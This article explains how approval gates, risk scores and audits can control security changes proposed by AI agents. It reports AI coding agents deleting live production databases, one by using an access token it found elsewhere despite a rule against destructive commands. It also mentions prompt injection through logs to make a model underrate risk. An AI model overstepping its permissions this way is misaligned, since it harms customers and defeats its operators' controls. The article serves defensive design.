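# Approval gates and post-action audits for security changes proposed by AI agents

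## How AI agents come to change security settings

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Responding usually means changing systems or their settings, such as by cutting an infected machine off from the network, disabling a stolen account, or blocking an address at the firewall, which controls what traffic can pass between networks. Traditionally, analysts made these changes by hand, or scripts made them by following prewritten rules. Some teams now give part of this work to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as software that uses an AI model, typically a large language model (LLM), to assess a situation, decide what to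 do and do it through connected tools.

The permissions that let an agent stop an attack also let it cause an outage. Teams can control its changes by deciding whether to allow each one before it runs and checking afterwards whether it was right.

### The work of a SOC

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) into detection, analysis and response. In detection, sensors on computers and networks raise alerts about suspicious activity. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects the sensors' logs and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. Analysis begins with triage, in which junior analysts sort real threats from false alarms and pass the serious cases to more experienced colleagues. Response starts with containment, which is any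 action that limits an attack in progress, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. The team then removes the attacker and restores what the attack damaged.

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

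### From playbooks to models

Automated security response is older than language models. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes as predefined sets of actions for specific security events. Playbooks use conditional logic. For example, if a user opens an attachment that matches known malware, the platform isolates the user's machine, blocks the sender and opens a ticket. Someone who reads the playbook beforehand can tell exactly what it will do.

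Fixed rules are predictable, but Mohsin and colleagues note that they often fail on attack patterns their writers did not foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behavior for an incident, isolate the machine or user involved, and disrupt services. To prevent this, it recommends that security staff choose in advance which steps to automate, engineers design the automation, developers check the effect on in-house software, and legal or compliance experts look for regulatory problems. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

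Much of this advance review becomes less effective when a model chooses the action. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the model reads a plain-language playbook and chooses each step based on the results so far. A reviewer can approve the playbook without knowing what the model will do during an incident. Because the model makes those decisions during the incident, a control has to check each action when the model proposes it.

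Agents gained the ability to change security settings in stages. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) starts with models that could only summarize and explain text, followed by models that call security tools, and then systems with strict formats for every call. Strict formats keep out malformed requests, but a model that misreads the evidence can still produce a well-formed call for the wrong action.

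Many agents do not contain threats themselves. Microsoft documents a triage agent that closes alerts it judges to be false alarms but leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat. When employees report suspicious emails, separate Microsoft software takes the agent's verdict, looks for similar threats and suggests remedies for an analyst to review and approve.

### One alert, step by step

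In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) ran a single alert through a small prototype, using login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In their scenario, an attacker has stolen a finance employee's credentials. The alert shows the employee's account on a finance workstation requesting a login ticket in connection with a finance database server.

Ordinary software handles the first steps, which take 18 milliseconds. It puts the alert into a standard format and looks up the account's privileges, the server's importance (9 out of 10), and the user's past access to that server (none).

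Then, as its last step, the language model, GPT-4, proposes explanations and gives each a confidence score. Misuse of the credentials to move between machines gets 0.74, abuse of the login ticket to gain higher privileges gets 0.52, and a harmless misconfiguration gets 0.21. The scores add up to 1.47, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations.

Ordinary software tests each explanation against a map of the network. The first passes, because a path between the two machines exists and the account's group memberships allow it. The second passes on the condition that the server holds certain administrator credentials. The software rejects the third because it finds no service or task linked to the user that would account for the request. It then ranks the possible responses with a formula:

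score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the workstation has a containment value of 0.92 and a business impact of 0.15, which give it a score of 0.599. Disabling the user's account scores 0.498 and monitoring alone scores 0.105, so the recommendation is to isolate the workstation. In the full design, a policy check sends responses with a high projected impact to an analyst and lets the rest proceed. Other software carries out the responses, monitors the results and adds them to the system's stored knowledge.

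The prototype took about 506 milliseconds, including 480 for the model. It ran on an artificial network of 50 nodes with simplified estimates of business impact, and it only simulated the responses, so there were no real outcomes to feed back. The innocent explanation failed because nothing in the records supported it, but an employee who took on a new task that morning might leave the same gap. The formula ranks responses to a real attack without assessing whether the evidence is good enough to act on. It has no term for the chance that the alert is false, so isolation would score 0.599 whether the model's confidence in an attack was 0.74 or half that.

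Designers try to keep the model from writing the command that carries out its choice. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model selects an action from a closed list (block an address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, run a prepared script) and supplies the target. Software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, writes the command from a template, and scans it for anything dangerous before a small program on the affected machine runs it. The model can still name the wrong target, because the software can check that a string is a valid internet address but not that the address belongs to an attacker.

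*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in 18 simulated ransomware-style attacks. The model investigated and filed a structured report, and fixed code decided whether to accept it. Thirteen reports led to a network block that contained the attack. The other five trials were missed containments, since an attack was under way in every trial. In four of them, the code rejected the report for faulty format, and in the fifth, the model filed a valid report that called for no action. The experiment did not measure how often such an agent would block harmless traffic.

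### How organizations ordinarily control changes

Companies had procedures for risky system changes long before AI agents proposed any. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a standard procedure in its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, first issued in 2011 and updated in 2019. Someone requests a change and the organization records the request. Staff determine whether the change needs formal control, analyze its effect on security and test it. The responsible group, called the configuration control board, approves it. Authorized staff make the change and verify that it went in correctly before closing the request. The organization also sets requirements for rolling back a change if problems occur.

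Some changes skip part of this process. An organization can approve routine types of change in advance, and NIST's examples are vendors' security patches and updated antivirus signatures. Staff still test and document these changes, but the board does not review each one. Other changes under formal control need approval beforehand unless an emergency leaves no time for it. In that case, staff make the change first and the board reviews it as soon as practical.

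A playbook resembles a pre-approved change because the organization has already reviewed that type of action and lets each instance run. An agent's containment action is harder to classify because it may be as urgent as an emergency change and as frequent as a routine one. A board that reviews a few emergencies a month could not keep up with an agent that acts every hour.

Existing change categories can also be a poor fit for AI agents. NIST lists creating, removing and updating accounts among the changes that are typically exempt from configuration control. The exemption makes sense for a help desk that sets up accounts for new employees, but an organization that extended it to an AI agent would let the agent disable any administrator's account without review.

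NIST observes that unless an organization restricts who can make changes, nothing stops people from working outside the process. The same is true of an AI agent that holds its own administrator password.

### Three changes at one company

Consider a fictional company whose agent can isolate a laptop, disable an administrator's account and delete a firewall rule.

An AI agent might isolate a salesperson's laptop after mistaking a software update for malware. The salesperson cannot work until an analyst spends a few minutes releasing the machine, so the company loses part of one person's day.

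A mistake with the administrator's account does more harm. It locks the administrator out and may cause automatic jobs that run under the account to fail. If a real attack is under way elsewhere, the company also loses the help of one of the people it needs to fight it. Another administrator can restore the account quickly if one is available.

The firewall rule is the worst of the three to get wrong, because deleting it can either block traffic the company needs or let in traffic it meant to keep out. If the rule allowed the company's web shop to reach its payment system, sales stop, and it may take an hour before anyone connects the failure with the deletion. If the rule kept outside traffic away from a customer database, nothing visibly breaks, and the database stays exposed until somebody notices. Restoring the rule is easy if the company kept a copy, but that doesn't recover lost orders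 or stolen records.

Requiring a person to approve every security change can give an attack time to do more damage. Ransomware on a laptop can spread to shared files while a request sits in a queue. An intruder who controls an administrator's account can create new accounts, so disabling the original one becomes less effective the longer it is delayed. Deleting a firewall rule is sometimes urgent too, because an intruder may have added it to let stolen data out, but the deletion can wait if the rule is simply no longer needed.

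The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out at least the last two of the company's three changes. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies also want humans to keep approving high-impact actions.

### The gate, the audit and the loop

An action gate is the point between proposal and execution where a system allows an action, holds it for approval or refuses it. The approver of a held action can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a gate with three tiers. Looking up information needs no approval. Reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, runs once a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. Disconnecting a machine from the network needs a human analyst's approval. Roy and Singh's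 prototype, by contrast, rated isolating a workstation as less disruptive than disabling a user's account, so designers do not yet agree on how to classify even the most common containment action.

A team can sort actions into classes so that it doesn't have to decide every case from scratch. An action class is a group of actions similar enough in effect and risk to share one rule and one track record. Each class can have a threshold, the score above which its actions may run without prior approval.

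A post-action audit is a review that uses evidence available later to judge whether executed actions were right. The verification step in ordinary change management is narrower and confirms only that staff made the change as approved and that it caused no new security problem. If the agent isolates the salesperson's laptop without technical problems, the change passes verification but fails the audit, because the laptop had no malware. For the audit, an action is wrong if it was unwarranted, hit the wrong target or did more harm than it prevented.

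The audit depends on records made at the time of the change. *SENTINEL-RL* keeps a tamper-resistant log of the evidence, the confidence, the policy version in force and any human sign-off. Koutidis and colleagues store each command with the model's rationale and the result.

With such records, a company can use audit results to adjust its approval gate. Say the fictional company sets its threshold for isolating laptops at 0.90. The agent proposes an isolation with a score of 0.93, the gate lets it through, and software isolates the laptop and logs the details. Some days later, an auditor uses the malware analysis to judge whether the action was right. After three months, the auditors have judged 100 isolations and found 12 of them wrong, more than the five the company was willing to accept. Nearly all 12 had scores below 0.95, so the company raises the threshold to 0.95, and proposals like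 the one at 0.93 now wait for an approver. If the auditors had found only one wrong action, the company might have lowered the threshold to save its analysts some work. Firewall deletions have no threshold yet because the agent has proposed only four, so a person still decides on each one.

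## What makes a change high-impact

A change's impact is the harm it could do if it is wrong. Staff at the fictional company can see that deleting a firewall rule is riskier than isolating a salesperson's laptop, but a gate can only apply that judgment if someone has translated it into properties that software can check.

### The parts of impact

Blast radius is how many systems, users or services a change could affect if it is wrong. Reversibility is how completely, how fast and at what cost a team can undo the change and its effects. Target importance is what the organization loses while the target is unavailable or exposed. Novelty is how much the change differs from ones the team has already made safely. Test coverage is the share of what the change touches that the team's checks would exercise. Novelty and poor coverage are reasons to doubt the other estimates, though they do no harm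 themselves.

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers web traffic for other companies' sites, illustrates several of these at once. On December 5, 2025, its engineers switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but switching it off caused about 25 minutes of errors for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The engineers followed a standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

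So a team that measures novelty by the action alone will miss cases like this one, where engineers applied a familiar action to an unfamiliar target. The blast radius also depended on how they deployed the change, since the same mistake on a few servers would have caused a much smaller incident. The engineers had been rolling out a related change gradually, but they switched off the testing tool through a system that updates every server within seconds.

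Existing tests don't necessarily provide assurance about the lines that just changed, as Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services. For example, a test that confirms the fictional company's web shop loads doesn't show whether outsiders can reach the customer database.

### Severity and confidence are different things

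A serious alert can call for a low-impact response. OASIS Open's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a standard format for sharing playbooks, has separate fields for the severity of the conditions a playbook addresses and the potential impact of running it, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard's example playbook, which searches for a piece of malware, has a severity of 70 but an impact of 5 because it only looks up an address in the logs. A playbook that changes firewall settings or moves laptops to a quarantine network would have a higher impact.

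A low-severity alert can also lead to a high-impact change. For example, an alert about an outdated firewall rule might lead an agent to delete the rule that connects the web shop to its payment system. If the company sent only severe alerts to an analyst, nobody would review the deletion before it happened. The standard leaves how to measure impact to the playbook author's judgment.

The agent's confidence also needs its own field. Suppose the agent is 99% confident about both isolating laptops and deleting firewall rules, and is right to be. It will still be wrong about once in a hundred times with each. Wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work for part of a day, while wrongly deleting a firewall rule might stop sales for an hour or let an attacker copy the customer database.

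*CCCE* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining software code, scores risk and confidence separately. The risk score includes blast radius, business criticality and gaps in test coverage, and the confidence score includes similarity to past successes. Test strength counts in both scores, although the paper calls the components independent, so a good test suite lowers the risk score and raises the confidence score. A security team using this design would have to watch for the overlap, because one overrated test suite could make a change look both safe and well supported.

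### Classes of action and levels of autonomy

One scheme written for security leaders sorts an agent's actions into five broad classes, mainly by what it would take to undo a mistake.

| Class | What it covers | What a mistake means |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying logs, tickets or mailboxes | Nothing changes, but the agent may expose sensitive data |
| Write | Changes the agent can undo in the same system without a saved copy, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account | Recoverable at some cost, once someone notices |
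| Send | Communicating outside the team, such as emailing a user | Nobody can take the message back |
| Spend | Committing money, credits or cloud capacity | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removing something, or destroying a state that only a backup or a rebuild can bring back | Possibly permanent |

To tell a write from a delete, the team lists every change the action makes and checks whether the agent could reverse each one with the permissions it already has. If the agent couldn't reverse one or more of them, the action is a delete. Killing a process is a delete because the program can restart but the contents of its memory are lost, and they may have been the only evidence of an intruder. Quarantining a file is also a delete, since restoring it depends on a stored copy that the security product eventually discards. The test doesn't count backups as a way to reverse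 a change, because a backup can fail.

These five classes are too coarse for an approval gate. Isolating a salesperson's laptop and disabling an administrator's account are both writes, but the company would want different rules for them. The classes mostly reflect how reversible an action is, so the team still has to subdivide them by target and blast radius.

The same scheme defines five levels of autonomy, and a team chooses one for each class of action. An agent might read logs without approval but need a person to approve every deletion. An action that falls into two classes gets the lower of the two levels. Mohsin and colleagues also define five levels for SOCs, and both sets borrow from the car industry's levels of self-driving.

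| Level | Scheme for security leaders | Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the work | Analysts handle alerts and responses by hand |
| 1 | AI recommends and drafts, and a person acts | AI ranks alerts and suggests responses, and analysts decide |
| 2 | AI acts after a person approves each action | AI automates routine work and waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3 | AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | AI blocks addresses and isolates compromised machines, and analysts step in for unusual cases |
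| 4 | AI acts, and a person audits afterwards | AI manages whole incidents, and analysts audit periodically |

The two versions of Level 2 are easy to confuse. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, the software starts isolating machines when it detects malware and asks an analyst only about critical servers and privileged accounts. Under the other scheme, it would also have to ask about the salesperson's laptop. A company that buys a "Level 2" product should therefore find out which actions need approval.

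Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy (A) to give an AI system:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is trust in the AI, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. All of them run from 0 to 1. For the most complex and risky task possible, C and R are both 1, and if each has a weight of 0.5, the formula for autonomy (A) reduces to A = T. A trust score of 0.9 then gives an autonomy of 0.9, which is Level 4, where the AI acts with minimal oversight. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, how it has performed and how uncertain it is. None of these makes a mistake less damaging, yet enough trust cancels out any amount of risk. This is a good reason to keep impact and confidence in separate fields and let high impact alone trigger approval.

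### A risk score and its blind spot

For network changes, Bilal and colleagues propose a simple score:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. In the proposed gate, a change runs only if it complies with policy, passes verification and scores no higher than the limit for the agent's level of autonomy. Verification checks that the network keeps required properties, such as that the web shop can reach the payment system and outsiders can't reach the database.

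Here is how the score would work for two of the company's changes. All the numbers are invented, including the weights.

| | Weight | Isolate the salesperson's laptop | Delete the rule that connects shop and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 − test coverage | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Risk score | | 0.075 | 0.680 |

With a limit of 0.30, the isolation runs and the deletion waits for an approver, which seems right. The same limit also allows the deletion of the firewall rule that keeps outside traffic away from the customer database. The rule protects a single server, so the company gives its deletion a blast radius of 0.1. The team has deleted many similar rules (novelty 0.2), and its tests cover most of the traffic the company needs (coverage 0.8). The score is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.15, which is below the limit. Verification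 would catch the mistake if someone had listed the database among the systems outsiders must never reach. Otherwise, the company exposes its customers' records, because the formula has no term for reversibility and the number of servers is a poor measure of what the records are worth.

A weighted risk score can rate an irreversible change too low even if it includes a term for reversibility. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rates skills, which are add-on packages that give agents new abilities, from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and combines the ratings into a weighted score. A skill with the maximum rating for both irreversibility and blast radius, and zeros for the rest, gets (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 2.7 = 3.89 out of 10. Anything up to 3.9 counts as "Benign". That may be defensible for screening skills, since the paper treats irreversibility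 as something that makes an attack worse and not as a means of attack. As a rule for security changes, it would allow an irreversible action that affects the whole company without review.

A weighted sum lets a good value for one factor make up for a very bad value for another. Taking the maximum avoids some of this. *Assay* (2026), which deals with software changes, sets the level of review by how many modules a change could affect and by the riskiest module among them, and requires human approval at the top level. Adding harmless modules to a change therefore can't dilute the risk of a dangerous one. But each module's risk is still an average of how often people change it and how many other modules rely on it. A module that ten others depend on and that nobody has changed for 90 days gets only 0.5 out of 1. In a company's network, the equivalent might be an old login server that everyone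 uses and people are afraid to modify.

Separate limits are more dependable. For cloud services, Bilal and colleagues suggest capping the number of users an action may affect, alongside other conditions that must all hold. Under their proposal, a good overall score cannot offset a failed check. They also divide actions into a low-risk group with well-tested ways to roll back and a high-risk group that includes permanent configuration edits and broad policy changes. Each organization decides where to divide the two groups and writes the boundary into policy, where the model can't reinterpret it. These are design proposals, and the survey finds much less evidence for agents that make changes than for agents that only read and diagnose.

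The fictional company could hold for approval any change that affects more than 20 people, touches a listed system or has consequences it can't undo. It would then use the weighted score only for changes that meet none of these conditions. Approvers would have more requests to read, so the company should set a condition only where that factor alone justifies a delay.

### Hard cases

The five-class scheme treats isolating a machine as a write, because the agent can reconnect it. *SENTINEL-RL* lists disconnecting a host as irreversible, along with shutting down a network segment. But it also has the agent prepare a rollback script for every action, which would make little sense if a disconnection were truly permanent. *SENTINEL-RL* is the more lenient of the two on cutting off a live session, which it calls reversible. The user may lose unsaved work, however, and the five-class scheme treats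 killing a process as a delete because of that kind of loss.

Reconnecting an isolated machine restores its network setting but doesn't undo the failures that occurred while it was offline. These failures matter little for a laptop, but a server that processes payments could have thousands of failed orders. "Isolate a host" should therefore be at least two action classes, one for laptops and one for servers.

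A firewall change made by people, without an AI agent, at the Australian telephone company Optus had consequences that no rollback could repair. On September 18, 2025, an upgrade shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls, according to an independent review covered by RNZ (2025). Most ordinary calls went through, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed for almost 14 hours. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to get through and links the failure to two deaths.

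The Optus firewall upgrade would have looked safe on several of the usual measures. Novelty was low because engineers had completed 15 similar upgrades in the previous months, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*. The company's monitoring showed nothing abnormal afterwards, but according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, it did not track emergency calls specifically. The review also found that some engineers had skipped the meetings held to assess the impact of the work, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025).

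Any estimate of reversibility should therefore include the time needed to notice a problem. At Cloudflare, automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes. Even if Optus had been able to undo its upgrade just as quickly, it would still have lost most of the 14 hours, because nobody was monitoring failed calls.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a faulty malware signature matches a harmless file on all 300 of the fictional company's laptops. The agent proposes 300 isolations, each of which affects one person and takes minutes to reverse. A gate that checks each isolation separately lets them all through, leaving the whole company unable to work. The scheme for security leaders gives an example limit of five workstations that an agent may isolate per incident without approval. That limit helps only if the agent treats the 300 alerts as one incident, so the company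 should also count isolations per hour across all incidents.

The order of changes also matters. Bilal and colleagues argue that a network has to meet its safety conditions at every step of a rollout, because a sequence can pass through a dangerous state on the way to a safe one. If the agent replaces one broad firewall rule with two narrow ones and deletes the old rule first, the shop is offline until the new rules are in place, so the gate should review the three steps as one change.

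Disabling a firewall rule has the same effect on traffic as deleting it for as long as the rule is off. That effect can be immediate, as it was in Cloudflare's case, where engineers only disabled something. Disabling is easier to reverse, though. It is a write instead of a delete, so someone can switch the rule back on without reconstructing it.

Disabling a rule before deleting it gives people time to discover a mistake before it becomes permanent. An agent could disable rules that have seen no traffic for 90 days, and an engineer could approve the deletions after a waiting period. This works well when errors are obvious, as when a shop stops taking payments, but badly for the rule protecting the customer database, because nobody complains that a database is exposed. It may also fail for a rule that the company needs only once a year, to switch to its backup data center, because the waiting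 period could end before anyone notices that the rule is disabled.

### What to record for each action class

A label such as "high" or "low" doesn't give enough information to handle these cases. The table shows what the fictional company might record instead, with invented limits.

| | Isolate an employee's laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Delete a firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
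| Broad class | Write | Write | Delete |
| Worst likely result of one mistake | One person can't work | Administrator locked out, automatic jobs fail | Sales stop, or outsiders reach customer records |
| Most allowed without approval | 5 per hour, across all incidents | 1 per day | None |
| Time to notice a mistake | Minutes | Minutes for the lockout, up to a day for failed jobs | About an hour for lost sales, possibly months for exposed records |
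| Time to undo the change | Minutes | Minutes, if another administrator is available | Minutes, with a saved copy |
| What stays lost | Part of a working day | Missed jobs, help during an attack | Orders, stolen records |
| Targets that always need a person | Laptops of the security team | The last active administrator | All |
| What counts as new | A type of device the agent has not isolated before | An account that runs an unfamiliar system | Any rule with an unknown purpose |
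| Checks that cover the change | Match between laptop and alert | List of jobs that use the account | Traffic records, and a test that outsiders can't reach the database |

The table describes action classes, so it leaves out the agent's confidence and the severity of the alert, which vary by proposal and reach the gate with each one. Someone who knows the systems has to fill in the table before an incident, name a person responsible for the entries and set a date for reviewing them. If nobody knows how long it would take to notice a mistake in an action class, the company should require approval for that class until somebody finds out.

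## How an approval gate is built and tested

The limits in the fictional company's table take effect only when software enforces them. Copying them into the agent's instructions is not enough, because an agent that misreads or ignores an instruction still has the permissions to act.

### A written rule that failed to prevent a deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to send the deletion command.

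Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces an explanation in which the agent quoted its instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the instruction did not literally cover databases, although the agent described the deletion as far worse than the examples in the rule. Broader wording might not have helped. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes to production systems.

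In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the database's host, Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered narrower tokens. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

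A token without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss whatever the agent decided, and a delay on both routes would have made the deletion easy to undo. PocketOS's agent was writing software, but a security agent that holds a firewall administrator's password has the same weakness.

### One firewall change, step by step

Suppose the fictional company's file server starts sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar outside address. The agent finds that firewall rule 48, created nine days ago, allows the traffic. It suspects that an intruder added the rule and proposes to delete it.

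The gate first checks whether "delete a firewall rule" is on its closed list of permitted actions, and rejects the proposal if it isn't. The list in Koutidis and colleagues' system includes blocking an address but not editing firewall rules, so the company has to add an entry and specify the details the agent must supply, such as which firewall and which rule.

Next, the gate checks that those details have the right format and identify exactly one rule. Without the second check, a command can delete more than intended. In *Spike-Killer*, Zeng and Yang (2026) describe using an AI model to help fix performance problems on a Windows laptop. A command that should have removed one startup entry deleted the section of the registry that held all the machine-wide ones. They recommend rejecting any command whose target is broader than the named object. The company's gate should therefore refuse a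 command that would delete the whole group of rules that contains rule 48.

The gate then applies the company's policy, using fixed rules outside the model. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against relying on a language model for this step if it reads the same untrusted content as the request. An attacker could plant text there that causes the model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. This matters in a SOC because attackers can influence much of what appears in the logs. The company requires a person to approve every rule deletion, so the gate holds this one regardless of the agent's confidence.

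Before requesting approval, the gate does a dry run, which estimates the effect of the change without making it. Software deletes rule 48 from a copy of the configuration and repeats the company's usual checks on the web shop and the customer database. It also searches the traffic records and finds that only the suspicious transfers have used the rule.

The gate saves the rule's text and its position, because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, and a rule restored to the wrong place may behave differently. The copy should be stored where the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also made its backups appear unavailable.

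The approver now receives the request, along with the agent's evidence, the result of the dry run and the plan for undoing the change. AWS recommends putting this information in the interface where the approver decides. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent framework LangChain lets people approve, edit or reject an action, while some other products let them approve it with comments.

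If the approver agrees, a separate program deletes the rule. The agent never holds the firewall password, and the program's account can only change rules on this firewall. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that an approval service issue a permit for one exact change. The permit works only once and expires if unused.

Finally, the program reads the configuration back from the firewall rather than relying on a message that the command succeeded. It confirms that rule 48 is gone and the rules around it are unchanged. Zeng and Yang discovered their missing registry section through a similar check and rebuilt the lost entries from a list they had made earlier. They conclude that human approval is necessary but not sufficient, since a person can approve a command with a misleading target. The company should also check that the data transfer has stopped, because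 the intruder may have found another route.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the approver agrees to delete firewall rule 48. A minute later, before the deletion runs, an engineer adds a rule near the top of the list and the firewall renumbers the rules below it. Rule 48 is now the one that lets the web shop reach its payment system. If the approval identifies the rule only by number, the program deletes the wrong rule and the shop can't take payments.

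An approval should record the exact action, which for a firewall change means the firewall and the full text of the rule, and the program should compare these with the current configuration before it acts. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in which Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code failed to match approvals to actions in this way. These three products are AI agents but not SOC tools. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a person approved a command without seeing some of its arguments, or approved a run on one machine that then took place on another. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of an approved script. The collection shows several ways approvals can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

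Some software for building agents leaves this problem to its users. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matches decisions to pending actions by their position in a list and doesn't check whether circumstances have changed before running them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models that updated support tickets. In 23 runs, something the approval depended on changed after the model requested an update. LangChain still made all 28 updates requested in those runs. With an added check, the system refused all 28.

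The timing of the check matters too. Another of the paper's experiments tested each method of checking on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes. Rechecking the target shortly before each change still let through nine of the unauthorized ones, partly because some approvals lapsed between the check and the change. A full check of the approval in the same indivisible operation as the change stopped all 12 and let every authorized change through. If the company's firewall doesn't support this, the program can block other edits while it checks and deletes the rule.

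A gate also has to check that a single approval meets all the conditions, because checking each condition separately can let an unapproved change through. Suppose one person approves the deletion of version 7 of a rule. An engineer then edits the rule, which becomes version 8, and a second person approves deleting that version but later withdraws the approval. The gate finds an approval that is still active (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so both checks pass even though no active approval covers version 8.

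Strict matching can cause unnecessary refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to a whole ticket, so changing a field the model had never read was enough to cause a refusal. If the company tied each approval to its entire firewall configuration, every routine edit would cancel all pending approvals. The company could instead tie each approval to the rule's text and the dry run's result. When other rules changed, the gate would repeat the dry run and ask for approval again only if the result was different.

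AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but only for a specific command, type of argument or resource. A standing approval to delete any firewall rule would remove human oversight from all such deletions.

### Why approvals should expire

An approval that is correct when given can become wrong shortly afterwards. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a service that distributes computing jobs. None involved security operations. Of the actions that were acceptable when checked, between 3.4% and 24.7%, depending on the system, were no longer acceptable given the system's state eight steps later. Eight steps would last two seconds in a system that updates four times a second, and longer in one that updates less often.

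Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose an action is acceptable only while a network loses less than 10% of its data packets. If the loss is now 4% and has recently been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. If the action would take eight steps to arrive, the system uses a fallback instead. With this rule, the share of approvals that were no longer valid after eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%. The estimate can be wrong if conditions change abruptly, and the rule may also block actions that would have remained safe.

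The state of a firewall rule is harder to reduce to one number, so the company would probably set a fixed time limit, such as 15 minutes for rule 48, and recheck the important facts before the deletion. The limit should run from when the agent collects its evidence, as it does in the study. If it ran from the approval, a request that had waited three hours in the queue would count as new.

### Timeouts, edits and failures

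The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. That is reasonable for most firewall changes. But blocking the deletion of rule 48 lets the data transfer continue, so the company might authorize a smaller step in advance, such as blocking the one outside address for an hour. Whatever it chooses, a click on "approve" after the deadline should have no effect.

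An approver may want to edit the proposal, for example to disable rule 48 instead of deleting it. The gate should treat the edited version as a new proposal and repeat the earlier checks, because people can also name the wrong rule. The approver then confirms the new version, and any approval of the deletion lapses.

When part of the gate fails, for example because the policy software doesn't respond, the gate can either fail closed and refuse the change or fail open and let it through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a check that failed open because a program it needed was missing. The check was supposed to stop a coding agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the bug.

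A gate for firewall deletions should fail closed. An attack may be under way when the gate fails, so analysts also need a way to make urgent changes themselves, with their own accounts and a record of what they did.

The hardest failure to handle is one that leaves the outcome unknown. Suppose the connection drops just after the program sends the command to delete rule 48. If the firewall received the command, it has deleted the rule and moved the next one up to number 48, so sending the command again would delete a second rule. The program should read the configuration before it retries.

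### Measured results from two security systems

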